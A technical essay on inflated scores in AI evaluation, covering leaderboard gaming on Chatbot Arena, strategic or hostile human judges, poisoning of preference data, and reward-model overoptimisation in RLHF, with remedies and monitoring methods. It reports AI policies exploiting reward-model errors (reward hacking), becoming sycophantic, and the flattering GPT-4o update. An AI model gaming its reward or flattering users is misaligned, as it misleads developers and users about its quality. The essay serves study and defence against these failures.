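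Players can also gain points in a closed pool, a group whose members play almost only one another. Claude Bloodgood, a Virginia prison inmate, reached a US rating of 2702 in 1996, the second highest in the country, mostly by beating other prisoners. Bloodgood denied fixing games, and a rating can become inflated without it. Someone who wins 99% of games against opponents rated 1900 will settle near 2700, even if those opponents would be rated 1400 anywhere else. A developer who compares each new policy only with the company's own earlier ones risks inflated ratings for the same reason.

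Players have a reason to lose deliberately when a worse record brings an easier draw or an easier prize. At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four badminton pairs for trying to lose group matches to get a better draw in the knockout stage. In chess, players may be tempted to lose so that they can compete for prize money reserved for those below a certain rating. US Chess limits this with rating floors, which normally stop a rating from falling more than 300 points below its peak. However, a player at the floor loses no points when beaten, while the winner still gains them.

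### The best of several noisy scores

Developers who enter models on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) have been able to choose which results the public sees, though they don't choose their models' opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed 2 million votes and found that some developers tested many versions of a model under anonymous labels, then published only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4, plus 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested 10, and academic laboratories tested none.

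The highest of several measured scores tends to overstate the true score, even if all the versions are equally good. In that case, each measured score is the same true score plus a random error with standard deviation s. The highest of N scores is at least as high as any given one and usually higher, so its error is positive on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, that average is 0.56s for two versions, 1.54s for ten and 2.25s for fifty.

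After n votes against equally strong opponents whose scores are known, s is about 2/√n units of log-odds, or 347/√n Elo points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Versions tested | Expected bias, 1,000 votes each | Expected bias, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

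*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a live test in which two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising. But a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

### The Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had simulated much larger gains, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. For the best of ten to be 100 points above average, the scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points, ten times the sampling error after 3,000 votes.

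*Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, objects that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions. The criticism is fair. If the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement errors have one of 10, the version with the highest measured score will be about 34 points above average, of which 27 or 28 are real and 7 are luck. LMArena considers helping developers find the better version to be part of a benchmark's purpose.

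LMArena also argues that the bias disappears because users keep voting. How fast it disappears depends on whether the old votes still count. If the public score uses only votes cast after the developer chooses a version, the expected bias is zero no matter how many versions the developer tried. If the score combines old and new votes, 3,000 new votes reduce the bias for 27 versions from 13 points to about 6, and 27,000 reduce it to 1.3.

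So the Arena was largely right about the size of the statistical bias, but other parts of the dispute remain. Collecting fresh votes doesn't help detect that a developer has tuned a model to the tastes of the Arena's voters, because those voters do prefer it. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The ordinary version did significantly worse, according to The Decoder.

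Access to data is also uneven. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena disputed an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9%. Most of that gap comes from different definitions of "open", since adding the 8.9% that went to fully open-source models to the open-weight share gives 38.6%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Private tests also bring in data. When the researchers ran three versions instead of one, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

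The value of this data is less clear. Adding more Arena data to the training mix raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers can train for Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't measure how much an Arena score would rise.

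Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena, according to its *FAQ*, earns money by selling evaluations to customers that include AI labs.

### Why publishing every score isn't enough

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that the Arena publish every result, including those of private versions. This would let readers see how many attempts lay behind a high score, but it would not remove the incentive to make them. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study a leaderboard where every entry is public and voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They prove that a developer with a real but uncertain chance of first place gains by entering a second copy of the same model, provided there are enough models and votes. If ten developers each enter one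 equally good model, each developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

In simulations based on Arena scores from January 2026, a single copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair and for models with many close rivals.

Hays and colleagues propose that every developer rank its own models. The leaderboard then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of the same model and ranks one first. If the first-ranked copy scores 1052 and the other 1069, both get 1052. If the first-ranked copy scores 1069, it keeps that score. Either way, the developer's best score is that of the first-ranked copy, which luck is as likely to lower as to raise, so the second copy brings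 almost no advantage.

The method relies on developers to rank their models correctly. A developer who cares mostly about the leaderboard for open-weight models might list an open model above a slightly better closed one, to protect it from the closed model's bad luck. An honest mistake can also distort the order, even with unlimited votes. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that ignores the developer's ranking once the votes have clearly separated two models.

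### The rules in 2026

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw a version during testing. If they release a version tested this way, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In 2025, LMArena promised to require 2,000 fresh votes after tests of more than ten versions, but the policy now requires only "enough". Tests of models that are already public must run to the end, and Arena then publishes the scores.

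The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) already included these terms. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended, and reweights votes so that showing a model more often doesn't bias its score. The reweighting doesn't affect how much data each developer receives. Arena hasn't adopted the paper's two strictest recommendations, to publish all private results and to cap the number of versions a developer can test at once, for example at three.

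Discarding the old votes is a stronger safeguard than a label. Arena did this in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### Developers of reward models

Unlike a player, a response can't enter a weak tournament or lose on purpose, but the policy that produces it can exploit the reward model's errors during training. Developers and judges can also distort the reward model's scores, because developers choose the comparisons, the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and the test, and judges supply the verdicts.

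Picking the best checkpoint is the same best-of-N selection. Suppose 20 checkpoints are each right on 75% of comparisons, and a developer tests them all on the same 1,000. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best checkpoint would appear to be right 77.6% of the time, a bias of 2.6 points. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias. A correlation of 0.75 between their errors would halve it to 1.3 points, still more than the hybrid reward model's lead over its baselines on RewardBench 2.

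A developer who picks the best checkpoint and reports its accuracy on the same comparisons can overstate that accuracy without intending to, and may be the only person misled. Using separate comparisons for the choice and the report removes this selection bias, however many checkpoints there are. Splitting 2,000 comparisons in half for this purpose raises the standard error of the reported accuracy from about 1.0 to 1.4 points.

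The second set is useful only if developers test on it sparingly, because a team that returns to it after every disappointing result is again picking the best of several scores. Developers can limit how often anyone tests on it, replace it after a fixed number of uses and publish the number of attempts with the result. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 20 can at least estimate how much of it is luck.

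Test comparisons can also be too easy, like Nakamura's opponents. If a reward model is right on 95% of pairs with an obvious winner and 60% of close ones, its accuracy is 77.5% on an even mix and 88% when four-fifths of the pairs are obvious. Reporting accuracy separately for each level of difficulty prevents easy pairs from inflating the score.

### Judges with interests or shortcuts

If careless judges decide 5% of verdicts by coin toss, a response that should win 99% of the time wins 96.6%, and its measured lead shrinks from about 800 Elo points to 580, but equally good responses still get equal scores. If partisan judges instead cast 5% of the votes, always for one company's responses, those responses win 52.5% of comparisons with equally good rivals, a lead of 17 points. That is more than the expected bias from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, and extra votes don't reduce it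 if the share of partisans stays the same.

A reward model that learns a bias towards one company's style from partisan judges also gives higher scores to similar responses to prompts those judges never saw.

Some judges take shortcuts. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers on a summarising task had used a language model. Those workers were writing summaries, but people paid to judge have the same reason to save time. A developer who believes the labels come from people may be training on the preferences of an unknown model.

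A small number of hostile labels can also have a measurable effect. In 2025, Rui Min and colleagues found in simulations on past Chatbot Arena votes that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In 2024, Tim Baumgärtner and colleagues reported that altering 1% to 5% of a preference data set could make the trained language model favour a chosen subject.

A judge with an interest in the outcome can influence it by exaggerating a real preference. Suppose nine judges each choose either of two responses half the time, and a tenth prefers the first 60% of the time. If all vote honestly, the first response wins 51% of comparisons. If the tenth judge always votes for it, it wins 55%, and its lead in log-odds is about five times as large. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues proved in 2025 that a single strategic judge can, in the worst case, pull standard RLHF arbitrarily far from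 what the group wants. They also proved that, with k judges, any method that gives none of them a reason to misreport can do k times worse than the best policy.

Developers therefore have to rely on audits, and a short audit is enough to catch careless judges. A developer can hide 20 comparisons with agreed answers among the ordinary ones and require at least 15 correct answers. A judge who guesses passes about 2% of the time, while one who is right 90% of the time fails about 1% of the time. A strategic judge can pass by answering the obvious questions honestly. To find such a judge, the developer has to record who gave each label and compare judges on the same pairs, with the source of each response hidden. If one judge prefers a company's responses in 60% of 400 comparisons where the others prefer them in 50%, the difference is four standard errors.

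Arena counts only votes that users cast before they learn the models' names. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. In May 2026 it began to correct for two biases in votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats. Users favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the organisation that had written the earlier replies. In simplified form, the log-odds that the left-hand model wins become

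a − b + γ + δm,

where a and b are the two models' scores, γ is the advantage of the left side, and m is 1 if only the left-hand model comes from the earlier organisation, −1 if only the right-hand one does, and 0 otherwise. Arena estimates γ and δ together with the scores. Random placement would cancel the first bias over many votes but not the second, which helps whichever organisations users already chat with most.

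A reward model's developer can add similar terms during training and leave them out when scoring responses. This corrects only the biases the developer thought to record. It can also remove credit for real quality. If longer answers are often better and also more popular with hurried judges, a term for length absorbs part of both effects.

Filters for unusual voters can flag an honest judge with minority tastes as a partisan. Before removing a judge's labels, a developer can show them some of the same pairs again in reverse order and ask for reasons. A judge who gives the same verdicts and can explain them probably holds a real preference, though a determined partisan could also pass this test.

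## Detecting when the policy exploits the reward model

Scores can also become misleading even when every judge is honest and nobody stands to gain from the result. Policy training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that the reward model overrates. If training goes on too long, the average score keeps rising while the responses get worse. This fault is called overoptimisation, and rating systems offer a weaker precedent for it than for any other fault in reward models.

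Rating farming is the closest parallel to a policy exploiting its reward model. Hikaru Nakamura gained points where FIDE's formula underestimated the favourite's chances, and a policy gains reward where the reward model's scores are too high. Both can happen without intent to cheat. But FIDE's formula takes only two ratings as input, so officials could identify where it was wrong and change one rule. A reward model takes a whole text, and nobody can list in advance all the texts it overrates. A policy also searches far more extensively for errors. Nakamura played 11 games against weak opponents, whereas a policy in one of the experiments below wrote about 177,000 responses in 460 training steps, and each step moved it towards responses its judge preferred.

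### Why the true score eventually falls

Random errors in the scores aren't enough to make responses worse. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average. In general, the real share of the gain is

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error).

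Stronger selection improves the true reward by less than the scores suggest, but it can lower the true reward only if the reward model makes larger errors where its scores are highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

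Human judgments were too expensive for measuring this decline precisely, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the true judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of these labels. The researchers then optimised against the small models while tracking the large model's score, which they treated as the truth. It rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the improvement R followed

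best of n responses: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. With best-of-n selection, the improvement peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with values up to 60,000.

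Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true score fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same divergence.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace true scores.

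The 2022 experiment measures only the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, so it misses any gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might no longer hold once policies could. It is no longer safe to assume that the strongest models are too weak to do this.

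### How far a data set can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the constants depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the achievable improvement in a simplified setting where every response has an independent true reward:

improvement ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

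Here s is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. K appears in the formula because stronger selection increases the divergence. Picking the best of N random responses takes a divergence of about log N − 1 and improves the true reward by at most s√(2 log N). The other term reflects the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest.

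With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, divergence beyond about 7.6 brings no further improvement. Ten times as many comparisons raise that point to 9.9 but increase the largest possible improvement by only 14%. Nobody can measure p directly, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. A developer who has found a good budget K by experiment can raise it by about 2.3 when the data set grows tenfold.

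Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained only 80.3%. The experiment is good evidence that returns from more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the test used new responses to new prompts. In the simplified setting, the data would contain no information about those responses. Real reward models can score them only because texts share features.

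### Two ratings for every snapshot

Raychev and colleagues brought the two-judge design closer to current practice by using generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdicts as text. Their answer-only judges give a verdict immediately, while their thinking judges write out their reasoning first. A fixed 32-billion-parameter reference judge labelled pairs of human-written stories, and judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained on those labels. The smaller judges then compared fresh pairs of responses, and their verdicts were used to train story-writing policies with DPO. Each pair was judged in both orders and dropped if the two verdicts conflicted.

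Every ten steps, the researchers saved a snapshot of the policy's responses and calculated its Elo rating under both the training judge and the reference judge. The table shows one run, in which a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge trained a policy of the same size. The last column converts each change in rating to a win rate.

| Judge | Rating at step 320 | Rating at step 460 | Implied win rate of the later snapshot |
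|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 1808 | 1972 | 72% |
| Reference judge | 803 | 502 | 15% |

The policy's rating rose over time under the training judge and fell under the reference judge. These opposite trends are meaningful, but the difference between 1808 and 803 is not, because the rows come from separate fits. Ratings of single snapshots are noisy, as the reference rating of still 577 at step 450 shows, but the overall drop of 301 points is much larger than the noise.

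In 2022, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well. In the newer experiments, however, accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted which judge would train the better policy. Thinking judges were more accurate at every size, but answer-only judges produced policies with higher peak reference ratings in seven of eight matched settings, by 126 points on average. Within one judge's training, an earlier checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The comparison between thinking and answer-only judges doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds also learned by different methods.

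With thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest reference rating around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end of training. The 2022 result measured the peak by divergence rather than training steps, so these findings don't directly contradict it.

The reference judge also has weaknesses. In one setting, 94% of the responses from the policy's highest-rated snapshot shared the same opening line. The reference judge also belongs to the same model family as the training judges and supplied their labels. This could favour the answer-only judges, since the reference judge also answers without reasoning. A different language model compared the best outputs from the two kinds of training and preferred those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm an advantage.

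### Length, formatting and flattery

Reward models tend to overrate several known features. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five of them by having a language model rewrite ordinary answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. They compared the preferences of four reward models and three language-model judges with majority votes from three people on 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the more structured version, such as one with a numbered list, 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

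The reward models' strongest preference was for structure, but they contradicted people on it only about 15% of the time, because people also liked lists. They contradicted people most often on vagueness and jargon, over 50% of the time. On flattery, the reward models' preferences resembled human ones, but the language-model judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who uses a language model to monitor a reward model may therefore miss flattery, or even encourage it.

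Efforts to remove a bias can also reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a short or long correct answer. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove this preference, sometimes chose a wrong answer over a long correct one. All five also preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

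Fein and colleagues then took questions that each reward model already answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Skywork-Reward-V2 with the Llama base, which gained so much from cleaner labels, did so in 31%.

A small bias towards agreement in the reward model can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and the reward model scores every such answer 0.5 higher than a correction. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/β). With β = 1, agreement rises to 29%, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 97%.

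Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) derive the general version of this result and show how to check for the problem before training. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they picked the best of N answers from an ordinary model, larger values of N increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more sycophantic on some prompts and more truthful on others, and an average over all prompts could hide both changes.

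A reward model can learn to reward flattery even when the judge's written instructions discourage it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had a language model judge responses according to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages flattery. A reward model fitted to those judgments still gave flattery a positive weight.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a flattering model reached the public. An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, developers had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had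 kept flattery in check.

Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users. It noticed the problem within days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours.

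OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The failure of the user trial is more instructive for monitoring, because the trial used new data but measured much the same thing as the added reward, which was whether users liked a response when they read it. A check needs to measure something different from the reward, as well as use a different judge. OpenAI has since added flattery tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

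### Monitoring a training run

The fixed panel that compares policies from year to year can also monitor a single training run. The developer saves a snapshot of the policy at regular intervals and uses the starting model's responses as the references. The panel's judge should play no part in training. Ideally it also has a different base model and different training labels, and people recheck a sample of its verdicts.

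Suppose each snapshot answers 400 prompts. The reward lead is the reward model's average score for the snapshot minus its average score for the starting model. The predicted win rate assumes the same lead on every prompt.

| Training step | Reward lead | Predicted win rate | Independent win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 180 words |
| 100 | 0.6 | 65% | 60% | 195 words |
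| 200 | 1.1 | 75% | 66% | 220 words |
| 300 | 1.5 | 82% | 67% | 260 words |
| 400 | 1.9 | 87% | 63% | 330 words |
| 500 | 2.4 | 92% | 56% | 430 words |

The gap between the predicted and independent win rates at step 100 could arise because the reward model's scores are too spread out, so it doesn't prove exploitation. After step 300, the predicted win rate rises while the independent one falls. This is stronger evidence, because stretching the scale can't reverse the direction of a change in win rate.

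The difference between two of these independent win rates has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. A reasonable rule is to stop training when the win rate falls more than two standard errors, or about 7 points, below its best value. The 4-point drop at step 400 could be chance, so the developer continues to step 500 and stops there because the drop has reached 11 points. With 1,600 prompts, the threshold would be about 3.4 points, and the developer would stop at step 400.

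The developer then chooses which snapshot to keep. The win rates at steps 200 and 300 are too close to tell apart, so the safer choice is the earlier snapshot, which has moved less from the starting model and gives shorter responses. The developer should measure the chosen snapshot again on new prompts, because the highest of several measured win rates tends to overestimate the true one.

To find out what the policy is exploiting, the developer can collect all six snapshots' responses to each prompt and rank them once by reward and once by the independent judge. The most useful responses to read are those ranked near the top by the reward model and near the bottom by the judge. In this example, many of them would probably be long. The developer can test whether length is the cause by shortening some of them without removing any content and scoring them again. If the reward drops but the judge's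 score doesn't, the reward model is overrating length. The developer can also count repeated openings, lists and compliments in every snapshot, because a judge that reads one response at a time can't detect that 94% of the responses begin with the same line.

Language-model judges can be accurate enough for this work. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), two of the authors rechecked 200 comparisons from different stages of training. The policy won 70.0% and 71.5% of them according to the two authors, and 68.5% according to the language model. The authors agreed with the model on about 75% of individual pairs and with each other on 78%. The check was small and covered a run without severe exploitation, so it doesn't establish how the judge would perform on responses that have drifted further.

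### How well the remedies work

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest remedy. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the true score at a given divergence. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward fell but the win rate rose. A penalty can also be too strong. When Raychev and colleagues varied the corresponding setting in DPO, the weakest of five values gave the highest reference rating, peaking at 1122, compared with about 378 for the strongest. Optimisation against their answer-only judge had evidently not yet reached the point where more of it did harm.

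Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. Suppose the starting model writes a certain response once in 485 million attempts. Raising its share to 1% adds only 0.14 to the KL divergence. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error that rare is about 5.9 and adds 0.06 to the average reward, which is less than the penalty of 0.14 when β = 1. But if the chance of an error larger than r falls only as 1/r², an equally rare error is about 22,000 and adds 220. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have errors of the safer kind, though future ones may not.

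Bounding the reward limits what a policy can gain from such errors. Fu and colleagues replace the score r with σ(r − r_ref), the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response beats a stored reference response with score r_ref. When the new response's lead over the reference grows from 3 to 6, the raw reward rises by 3 but the bounded reward rises by only 0.045. Fu and colleagues compared this method with others by training a 2-billion-parameter policy for one pass over the data. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model.

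| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0% |
| Score from a model trained to separate quality from length | 0% |
| Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Bounded reward, σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

The differences are large, but they were measured at the end of training, after the raw reward had already ruined the policy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the reward does little to improve the best snapshot of a run. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. They also found that the bounded reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so a plateau is a convenient signal to stop. With one of their four base models, the raw reward caused no evident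 collapse, so the bound had less to prevent. A bound also doesn't change which of two responses scores higher when both have the same reference, so a reward model that scores flattery higher will still do so.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles outperform single reward models, but ensembles only partially protect against exploitation because their members share errors. The averaged model in the table is a variant that uses less compute, since it needs only one pass per response.

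The evidence for larger judges is more consistent. In the 2022 experiment, larger reward models slowed the decline in true score. Raychev and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at a reference rating of 1488 with an answer-only judge of its own size, 1549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy. With thinking judges, however, the largest did slightly worse than the second largest.

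Developers can also correct a known bias directly. Fein and colleagues located the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones, then removed it before computing the score. This reduced the length bias, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method worked for hesitant answers but not for flattery, because removing agreement with users' mistakes also removed agreement when they were right. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer that exaggerates the bias loses. This reduced disagreement with human majorities only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

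Correcting one bias may lead the policy to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training a policy to exploit only length or only flattery increases both. A length correction for DPO-type methods failed to prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. After correcting a bias, the developer needs to train a policy against the new reward model and repeat the independent comparisons, checking for both the corrected bias and the other known ones.
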